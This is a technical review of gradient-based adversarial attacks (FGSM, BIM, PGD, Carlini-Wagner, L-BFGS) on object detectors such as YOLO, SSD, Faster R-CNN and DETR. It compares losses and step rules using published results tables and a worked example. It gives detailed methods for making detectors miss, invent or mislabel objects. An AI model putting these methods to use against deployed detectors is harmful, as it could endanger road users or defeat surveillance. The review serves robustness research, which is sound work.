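# Comparing gradient-based attacks on object detectors: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS

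## Object detectors, perturbations and the five attacks

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to spot intruders. An adversarial attack changes the pixels of an image, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the detector returns an incorrect list.

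Research on such attacks began with image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to a picture could alter its label, and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Five attack methods came out of that work over the next four years: L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All five use the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Network training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

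Moving these methods to detectors takes some care, because a detector produces a great many overlapping guesses and then throws most of them away.

### From an image to a list of boxes

Take a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. The detector first turns it into a large set of candidate boxes. In the notation of Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, candidate number $i$ is

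$$\hat{o}_i = (\hat{b}^x_i,\ \hat{b}^y_i,\ \hat{b}^w_i,\ \hat{b}^h_i,\ \hat{C}_i,\ \hat{p}_i)$$

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of the box. $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness, the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and $\hat{p}_i$ is a vector with one probability for each class.

The first YOLO detector divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, for a total of 98 candidates. Each cell has 30 output values: five for each box (position, size and confidence) and 20 class probabilities that the two boxes share (*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, 2023). YOLO scores a box by multiplying a class probability by the box's confidence (*You Only Look Once*, 2015). For example, if the cell at the centre of a dog predicts a box with a confidence of 0.9 and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the box scores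 0.72 as a dog. Later detectors work the same way with thousands of candidates.

Two filters then reduce the set. A confidence threshold removes the boxes with low scores. Several boxes on the same dog usually remain, since neighbouring candidates cover nearly the same pixels, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. As Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, discards the other boxes that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the best remaining box.

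NMS makes it harder to hide an object from a detector. Suppose a perturbation pushes the best dog box below the confidence threshold. NMS would have discarded the second-best box because it overlaps the best one, but now it keeps that box, and the detector still reports the dog. To hide the dog, the attacker has to push every candidate box that covers it below the threshold.

Detectors differ in where their candidates come from. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes together in a single run of the network, starting from grid cells or from anchors, which are reference boxes of various shapes spread over the image. In the best-known two-stage detector, described in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), a region proposal network scores the anchors for objectness, and a second stage classifies the most promising regions and refines their boxes. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern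 convolutional object detectors* (2016) reports that the second stage typically receives 300 proposals.

Transformer detectors need neither anchors nor NMS. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) designed DETR to output a fixed number of predictions at once, each either an object or "no object". *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives that number as 100 for COCO, a standard benchmark of annotated photographs. The average COCO image contains about 7 objects, so most of the predictions should be "no object". During training, a matching step pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the network learns not to report the same object twice.

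### Scoring the output

To say how much damage an attack has done, an evaluator needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as right. The usual rule rests on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels sits 20 pixels to the left of a true box of the same size, they overlap by 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. A real object that no prediction matches is a false negative.

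Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a single pair of values depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across the whole range of thresholds. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence, records precision and recall at each step down the list, and averages the precision at equally spaced levels of recall.

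Suppose the test images contain four dogs and the detector returns four dog boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision after each box is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75. Recall reaches only 0.75 because the detector missed one dog. AP averages the best precision available at or beyond each of eleven recall levels from 0 to 1. Here that precision is 1 at six levels, 0.75 at two and 0 at three, so AP is 0.68.

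Mean average precision (mAP) has two meanings in the literature, which matters when comparing scores between papers. Chow and colleagues average the AP over all classes. Nguyen and colleagues average over both classes and several IoU thresholds, as COCO does, and Carion and colleagues report their multi-threshold COCO score simply as AP. The box that was 20 pixels off counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly can therefore lower the COCO score without changing the single-threshold score.

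### Two optimisation problems

Write $x$ for the clean image, as a list of $n$ pixel values, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change added to them. The attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$. Two measures of size recur throughout the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

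(A third measure, L0, counts the altered pixels.) The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm that the attacker may use.

The first way to set up an attack is to fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $L$ is the adversarial loss, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, and $p$ picks the norm. The last condition keeps every pixel value legal. The other way is to fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

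$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = y^{*},\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

In an attack on a classifier $f$, the target output $y^{*}$ is a specific wrong label. Chow and colleagues replace this label with a specific wrong list of detections for a detector.

Three of the five attacks address the first problem, and all three were built around the L-infinity norm. The oldest is FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. This takes one pass, meaning one forward and one backward run of the network. BIM, from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), repeats the step at a smaller size and clips the image back into the budget each time. PGD is nearly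 the same procedure as BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from many random starting points inside the budget and proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner address the second problem. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues combined the size of the perturbation and the loss for the wrong label into one weighted sum, minimised it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared different loss functions and built versions of their attack for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. They reported less distortion than earlier methods in every case tested on standard classifiers.

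All five attacks find approximate solutions, because the loss of a neural network has many local maxima and the smallest perturbation is hard to compute. A successful attack proves that a damaging perturbation of that size exists, which is why Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. But an attack can fail even when such a perturbation exists, because its search may be poor.

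All five are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. An outsider seldom has that access but can run the attack on a similar model and try the result on the real target, where it usually works less well. Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption conservative for testing because it gives the attacker every advantage.

### Reading a budget

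A value of epsilon is meaningful only with a norm and a pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, while Carlini and Wagner use 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. Goodfellow and colleagues use another scale in an example where epsilon is .007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the conversion their network applies to its input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is about 0.004.

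The two norms also measure different things. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, one of the sizes at which Chow and colleagues tested YOLOv3, has 519,168 values. If each value changes by 0.031, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is about 22. An attacker could reach the same L2 norm by changing about 500 values from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone, but the L-infinity norm would then be 1. The definition of "L2" also varies between papers. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel, while Chow and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner decline to choose the norm that best matches what people notice, and say that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly.

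### Four ways for a detector to fail

A classifier has failed once its one label changes. A detector returns a list, and the list can go wrong in four ways.

- It can miss an object that is there, which counts as a false negative and lowers recall. Attack papers call this object vanishing.
- It can invent an object, a false positive. The usual name is fabrication.
- It can put the wrong label on a correctly placed box. The score suffers twice, through a false positive for the wrong class and a miss for the right one.
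- It can misplace or mis-size a box. If the IoU falls below the threshold, this too costs a false positive and a miss; if it stays above, the score does not register the error.

An attacker may aim for one of these failures or accept any of them. Chow and colleagues tried both with their own attack, TOG. In one targeted example, the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella and still found the other objects in the scene. They also attacked Faster R-CNN on four photographs without aiming for a particular failure. On three of them, the detector found none of the real objects and reported false ones. On the fourth, a picture of two cats, it reported nothing. Two attacks that result in the same mAP may therefore cause different failures, and reporting nothing poses a different problem for a car than reporting false objects.

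The step rules of classifier attacks also work on detectors, but the attacker has to adapt the loss. A detector's training loss combines separate terms for objectness, position and class, and the attacker must choose which of them to follow. TOG takes a step along the sign of the gradient and projects the result back into the budget, exactly as PGD does. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) likewise notes that researchers have adapted FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner to DETR, which has no anchors or region proposals to attack. Chow and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they conclude from the complexity of detection that attack techniques for classifiers "are not applicable" to detectors.

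## Choosing the loss that the attack changes

An attack on a classifier usually changes the loss that compares the predicted label with the correct one. A detector's training loss sums several such comparisons over thousands of candidate boxes. The attacker can use the whole sum, one part of it, or a new loss written for the attack. This choice determines the gradient and therefore the kind of error the attack produces.

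### The terms of the training loss

Chow and colleagues write the training loss as the sum of its objectness, box and class terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

To compute the terms, the training program first matches each real object in the image to a candidate box. The remaining candidates count as empty.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, spell the terms out for YOLOv4, a one-stage detector. Their objectness loss is a cross-entropy. With a target of 1 for matched candidates and 0 for empty ones, it comes to

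$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{k\ \text{matched}} \log \hat{C}_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k\ \text{empty}} \log\,(1-\hat{C}_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A matched candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. If an attack pushes its objectness down to 0.1, it adds 2.3. An empty candidate adds almost nothing at an objectness of 0.01 and $2.3\lambda$ at 0.9. An attacker can therefore raise this loss either by hiding real objects or by inventing false ones, and because empty candidates far outnumber matched ones, there are many more places to invent an object than to hide one.

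The box loss in YOLOv4 is one minus the IoU of the predicted and true boxes, plus penalties for the distance between their centres and for a difference in shape. An attack that raises this loss pushes boxes off their objects. The class loss is a cross-entropy on the class probabilities of matched candidates. Raising it changes labels. Neither loss acts directly on empty candidates.

In practice, an attack on one loss term can also damage the rest of the output, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) gives two reasons for this. The class and box predictions come from the same base network, so a perturbation that corrupts the network's features harms both. NMS also uses both class scores and box positions to select which boxes to keep.

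Some detectors have no objectness output at all. SSD has one branch for classes and one for boxes, and it treats "background" as an extra class. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) gives the class loss for this design as

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{matched}} \log \hat{p}_i^{\,\text{true}} \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{empty}} \log \hat{p}_i^{\,\text{background}}$$

In SSD, the classification loss also covers objectness, because background is one of the classes. Raising this loss can change an object's label, make the detector classify an object as background, or make it detect an object where there is only background. Attacking the classification loss can therefore cause a much wider range of errors in SSD than in YOLOv4, and this difference explains some results that seem to conflict.

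### One step rule, four goals

TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, shows how much an attacker can do by changing only the loss. Let $x'_t$ be the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size, $\Pi$ the projection back into the budget, and $O$ the correct list of objects. The four versions are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x'_t, O)\right]\\
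\text{vanishing:}\quad & x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{obj}}(x'_t, \varnothing)\right]\\
\text{fabrication:}\quad & x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{obj}}(x'_t, \varnothing)\right]\\
\text{mislabelling:}\quad & x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x'_t, O^{*})\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The untargeted version climbs the full training loss, away from the correct list, and accepts whatever error results.

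The vanishing and fabrication versions use the empty list, $\varnothing$, meaning the image should contain no objects. Every candidate then counts as empty, and the objectness loss is lowest when every $\hat{C}_k$ is near zero. The vanishing attack decreases this loss to remove detections, while the fabrication attack increases it to create them, so the two differ only in the sign of the step.

To cause mislabelling, the attacker writes a list $O^{*}$ with the correct boxes and the wrong labels, then takes gradient steps that reduce the full loss against $O^{*}$. The class term moves each predicted label towards the chosen one, while the objectness and box terms keep the detections in place.

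Chow and colleagues ran all four on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The L-infinity budget was 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. As the wrong label for each object, they tried both the incorrect class that the detector found most likely and the one it found least likely. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely wrong label | Least likely wrong label |
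|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

Every version brings the score close to zero, but the outputs differ. When Chow and colleagues counted detections, the vanishing attack lowered the number at every confidence threshold, the fabrication attack raised it sharply, and the mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. Causing any wrong label was also easier than causing a specific one. When the attack targeted the least likely class, almost every object lost its correct label, but fewer than 80 percent received the target label.

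The vanishing attack was weakest on the SSD models, leaving 5.54 on SSD300 and 6.23 on the larger SSD512. This may be because SSD has no objectness output, so the attack has to work through the background class.

With a perturbation spread over the whole image, the objectness loss took Faster R-CNN to 0.14, the lowest score in the table. This result is less expected, because *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) argues that lowering objectness may not be enough to hide an object from this detector, whose second stage still has to classify each region. That argument concerns patches, which are visible patterns confined to a small part of the image. Objectness has been the usual target for patches too. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), an early patch attack was tested with three losses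 based on detection scores and worked best when it minimised the highest objectness in the image, and many later attacks copied this approach.

### Following one term at a time

The TOG results do not show how much each loss term contributes, because the versions of TOG pursue different goals. Choi and Tian separated the terms. They trained YOLOv4 to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians on half of the 7,481 labelled images in KITTI, a set of road scenes, and used the other half for validation. The clean detector had an mAP of 80.10 percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

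They then ran FGSM and ten-step PGD, changing only the loss. The usual rules for moving the pixels applied to detectors unchanged, contrary to what Chow and colleagues had concluded about classifier attacks. The loss had to change because the attacker now needs a list of objects, a way of matching them to candidates, and a decision about which terms to include.

The table gives the points of mAP lost. Epsilon is on the 0 to 255 scale, and PGD used a step size of 1.

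| Attack | Epsilon | Box loss | Class loss | All three terms | Objectness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 8.42 | 10.49 |
| FGSM | 4 | 3.20 | 3.15 | 13.88 | 16.85 |
| FGSM | 6 | 6.08 | 5.65 | 17.88 | 22.53 |
| FGSM | 8 | 10.44 | 9.65 | 22.04 | 27.31 |
| PGD | 2 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 42.44 | 42.64 |
| PGD | 4 | 4.11 | 2.64 | 51.47 | 51.67 |
| PGD | 6 | 7.00 | 5.91 | 54.17 | 54.39 |
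| PGD | 8 | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.48 | 55.83 |

These entries are reductions in mAP, not the mAP that remains. A separate experiment in the paper confirms this by listing the undefended detector at 28.43 under the objectness attack with PGD at epsilon 4, which is 80.10 minus 51.67. The same subtraction confirms the column for all three loss terms. The abstract describes the objectness attack as "45.17% more effective" than the box attack, but 45.17 is the difference in mAP points between their reductions of 55.83 and 10.66. The objectness attack reduced mAP by about five times as much as the box attack.

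A single FGSM step along the objectness gradient at epsilon 8 lowered the detector's score by 27.31 points, while ten PGD steps along the class gradient lowered it by only 9.59. On this detector, FGSM with a good loss therefore did more damage than PGD with a poor one. The extra steps doubled the damage from the objectness loss but added little to the damage from the box and class losses. With the objectness loss, PGD at epsilon 2 did more damage than FGSM at epsilon 8.

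Adding the box and class terms to the objectness term did not improve the attacks. With PGD the difference was below 0.4 points, and FGSM did 2 to 5 points worse with the full loss. Choi and Tian found the same ranking of the losses on a set of traffic images from COCO, where the clean mAP was 66.10. PGD at epsilon 8 lowered it by 47.08 points with the objectness loss and by less than 4 with the box or class loss.

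It is less certain why objectness mattered so much. Choi and Tian suggest that both classification and localisation depend on it. They also plotted attacked versions of one KITTI image in two dimensions. The versions made with the class loss and those made with the box loss formed separate groups, and those made with the objectness loss partly overlapped both. One image is weak evidence for a general explanation. A simpler explanation, based on the loss formula, is that objectness is the only one of the three terms that applies to the empty candidates. In Choi and Tian's examples, the objectness attack did produce many false positives, and the other attacks far fewer.

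An attack can overturn a YOLO detector's labels, even though attacking the class loss had little effect in Choi and Tian's tests. The mislabelling version of TOG reduced YOLOv3's mAP to about 3 percent at nearly the same budget. That attack stepped towards a chosen wrong label, whereas Choi and Tian stepped away from the correct one. There were also 20 classes instead of three.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, raise a different objection to Choi and Tian's method, arguing that it ignores individual boxes and therefore puts noise in the wrong places when an image contains several objects. Their attack follows the gradient of the sum of all three terms, multiplied by a mask that is zero outside the boxes the detector currently reports. It uses the gradient's size as well as its sign. On COCO, the attack reduced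 mAP from 40.02 to 0.05 for the largest YOLOv8 model and from 27.90 to 0.10 for Faster R-CNN. These are strong results, but Pham and colleagues report no run without the mask, so it is unknown how much the mask contributed. Overlapping objects remained difficult. An image with an orange inside a person's box took about 580 steps, compared with 90 for an image whose boxes did not overlap.

### Sparse outputs and the focused loss

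*Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) proposed restricting the loss to certain outputs, whereas a mask restricts the attack to certain pixels. RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, scores about 100,000 candidate boxes for each of COCO's 80 classes, or about 8 million scores per image. SSD has about 8,000 candidates and 640,000 scores. When Cilloni and colleagues ran RetinaNet on a COCO photograph, 99.98 percent of its scores were at or below 0.05. Many of the remaining 1,600 or so were still too low to pass the confidence threshold.

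A loss that sums over every output spends part of its gradient on boxes that the detector was going to discard anyway. Cilloni and colleagues replaced it with a sum over the high scores only:

$$FA(\hat{y}, t) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \max(0,\ \hat{y}_{ij} - t)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for class $j$, and $t$ is a threshold. If $t$ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.5, and the lowest score has no influence on the gradient. The attacker steps down this loss until no confident detection remains. The method needs neither the correct labels nor the training loss. (The algorithm as printed adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the scores. Since the paper states that the attack minimises them, anyone implementing it should subtract.)

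The results on Pascal VOC, as mAP from 0 to 1, were:

| Detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Focused, one step | Focused, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 0.686 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.778 | 0.431 | 0.388 | 0.204 | 0.056 |

FGSM and the one-step focused attack both move each pixel once by the full budget, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of losses. The focused loss did much better on both detectors, but it had some tuning. Cilloni and colleagues searched over ten settings and chose a threshold of 0.1 for SSD300 and 0.5 for Faster R-CNN. At 0.5, SSD300 often had no score above the threshold, which makes the gradient zero. They also do not specify which loss their FGSM and PGD used.

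The PGD scores are suspiciously high. Cilloni and colleagues set the step size to epsilon divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget only if all its steps go the same way. If one of five steps goes in the opposite direction, the value ends at 60 percent of the budget. The attack therefore has little room to correct its course. Choi and Tian's PGD had plenty of room, because it could cover a distance of 10 within a budget of 2.

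The five-step focused attack had the same handicap, so the comparison within the table still favours the focused loss. But the table makes ordinary PGD look much weaker than it is. Chow and colleagues followed the plain training loss for ten steps and reduced SSD300's score on VOC from 76.11 to 0.86 percent, while the PGD of Cilloni and colleagues left SSD300 at 53.1 percent. The two SSD300 models have different base networks, but that alone probably doesn't explain the 52-point gap.

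Researchers on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, have dealt with crowded losses in other ways. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* chooses between the class and box losses, and *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) writes its objective as a sum over objects of whichever loss is larger:

$$L_{\text{mtd}} = \sum_{i} \max\left\{\ell_{\text{class}}(i),\ \ell_{\text{box}}(i)\right\}$$

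*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps the class loss and the box loss of each object separately, so that one object with a very large loss cannot dominate the gradient. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls maximising the full loss "sub-optimal" when the target is a single object. The full loss disturbs box positions needlessly and includes predictions unrelated to the target. The paper's attack uses only the class loss of the predictions matched to that object.

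### Loss and step rule in newer tests

The experiments by Choi and Tian and by Cilloni and colleagues date from 2022 and cover older detectors. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (*LipSSD*, 2026) compared a wider set of losses at equal L2 budgets. They attacked a standard SSD and their own LipSSD, which limits how much a small change in the image can alter its layers' outputs. They used PGD on the class loss, PGD on the box loss, three versions of TOG, and DAG, an older attack based on class scores. The table gives mAP in percent.

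| Detector and data | L2 budget | Clean | PGD, class | PGD, box | DAG | TOG fabrication | TOG vanishing | TOG mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, VOC | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| LipSSD, VOC | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SSD, KITTI | 1 | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 34.8 |

On the standard SSD with VOC images, the budget was large enough for every attack to bring the score close to zero, so these results can't show whether the choice of loss matters. An evaluator who tried only the mislabelling attack on LipSSD would conclude that it had lost less than 5 points, while PGD on the class loss lowered its score by 40. The budget on KITTI was much tighter, because the images were larger and the norm was smaller, and there too the score varied by up to 14 points depending on the loss.

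The attacks ran for different numbers of steps (40 for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG), but the two PGD columns can be compared directly because they differ only in the loss. On LipSSD the class loss did far more damage than the box loss, even though Lébé and colleagues constrained the class branch and left the box branch free. The class loss was also strong on the KITTI images, where Choi and Tian had found it almost harmless to YOLOv4. The detectors' designs probably explain the difference, because SSD's class loss also covers the background. However, the box loss did more damage to the standard SSD on LARD, a set of runway images, where PGD left it with 1.6 percent using the box loss and 2.6 percent using the class loss.

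Researchers still have no standard choice of loss. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, runs PGD on the sum of the classification and localisation losses. On a detector with a separate objectness output, that sum omits the objectness loss, which caused nearly all the damage in Choi and Tian's experiments.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, changed the loss and the optimiser separately on the same detector. Their basic attack used ten PGD steps at an epsilon of 8/255 to lower the total confidence score across all output cells. It removed 99.6 percent of the detections on YOLOv3-tiny, a small conventional detector. On EMS-YOLO, whose units pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values, it removed only 29.0 percent, but nearly all the remaining detections were wrong, and mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

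When Kang and Baek replaced the confidence sum with a margin loss from Carlini and Wagner, the attack on EMS-YOLO removed 69.1 percent of the detections and left an mAP of 0.063. When they instead ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the attack removed 89.0 percent and left an mAP of 0.056. The mAP hardly changed, but the failure shifted from false detections to missing ones, and changing the optimiser had the larger effect. Much of that effect probably came from the number of steps, since 100 steps of plain PGD moved the result in the same direction. EMS-YOLO was the only one of four pulse-based detectors to keep most of its detections under the basic attack, so these results are weak evidence for whether the loss or the step rule matters more in general.

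## Attacks with a fixed budget: FGSM, BIM and PGD

FGSM, BIM and PGD all move pixel values along the sign of the gradient. They differ in the number of steps, the step size and the starting point, and these settings can affect whether a detector still detects an object.

The formulas below raise a loss. An attack that lowers one subtracts each step instead.

### FGSM

1. Run the detector on the clean image $x$ and compute the loss $L(x, y)$ against the correct list of objects $y$.
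2. Run backwards through the network to get the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$, which has one number for each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

4. Clip the result to the legal pixel range.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule by treating the loss as linear near the clean image:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

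Each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and uses the whole budget. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each change is tiny, but together they can have a large effect because they all increase the loss. On a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, with an average gradient magnitude of 0.0001 per value and an epsilon of 0.031, the loss rises by about 1.6.

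For logistic regression, a model with a single linear score, the rule is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. At an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and a linear approximation of it gets worse as the step gets longer. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM against an image classifier, Inception v3, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The smallest values of epsilon halved its accuracy, but raising epsilon to 32 (out of 255) reduced it little further. Accuracy approached zero only at an epsilon of 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures.

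### BIM

BIM recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can follow a loss that bends.

1. Start from the clean image, $x'_0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x'_t$.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the legal range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of steps.

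In one line:

$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x'_t, y)\right\}$$

The clip keeps each pixel within epsilon of its original value and within the valid pixel range. If a pixel starts at 250 on the 0 to 255 scale and epsilon is 8, BIM can move it anywhere from 242 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which is ten steps at an epsilon of 8. They chose this rule of thumb to let a pixel value change by the full budget while keeping the computation manageable. In their ImageNet test, BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that.

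### Two boxes and three pixels

Repetition has a further use on a detector, where one perturbation has to deal with many boxes at once. A small example shows how.

Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes on two different objects and reports a box when its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, is above zero. The image has three pixels, and the logits depend on the changes to them as follows:

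$$z_1 = 0.2 + 3\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 0.5\delta_3, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 - 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 0.5\delta_3$$

To hide both objects with an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker minimises the sum of the positive logits. Both logits are positive at the clean image, and the gradient of their sum is (1, −2, 1), so the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. FGSM changes each pixel once by the full 0.1, while BIM here uses a step of 0.02.

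| Attack | Changes to the three pixels | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| FGSM | −0.10, 0.10, −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| BIM, step 1 | −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| BIM, step 2 | −0.04, 0.04, −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| BIM, step 3 | −0.06, 0.06, −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| BIM, step 4 | −0.04, 0.08, −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| BIM, step 5 | −0.02, 0.10, −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

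FGSM hides the first object and leaves the second with a higher score than before. BIM hides both.

Lowering the first pixel reduces $z_1$ but raises $z_2$. Because the first box has the larger weight, both attacks start by following the gradient of the sum and lowering the pixel. FGSM lowers it by the whole budget in one step, which pushes $z_1$ much further below zero than necessary. After BIM's third step, the first box no longer contributes to the loss, so the gradient comes from the second box alone and BIM starts raising the pixel again.

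A larger budget would not make FGSM succeed. Along its fixed direction, $z_2$ equals $0.1 + 0.5\epsilon$, so the second object becomes harder to hide as epsilon grows. Each logit is linear here, but their sum changes slope whenever one of them passes zero, and FGSM computes the slope only once. Goodfellow and colleagues note a similar conflict in multiclass classifiers, where usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class.

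A real detector has thousands of candidates, and each score depends on a wide area of the image, so such conflicts are probably common. They may partly explain why ten PGD steps did about twice as much damage as FGSM when Choi and Tian attacked the objectness loss of YOLOv4.

### PGD

PGD adds a random start and, optionally, restarts.

1. Draw a random change for each pixel value, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, add it to the clean image, and clip to the legal range.
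2. Run BIM's loop from there, with a projection in place of the clip:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x'_t, y)\right]$$

3. Go back to step 1 as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging result.

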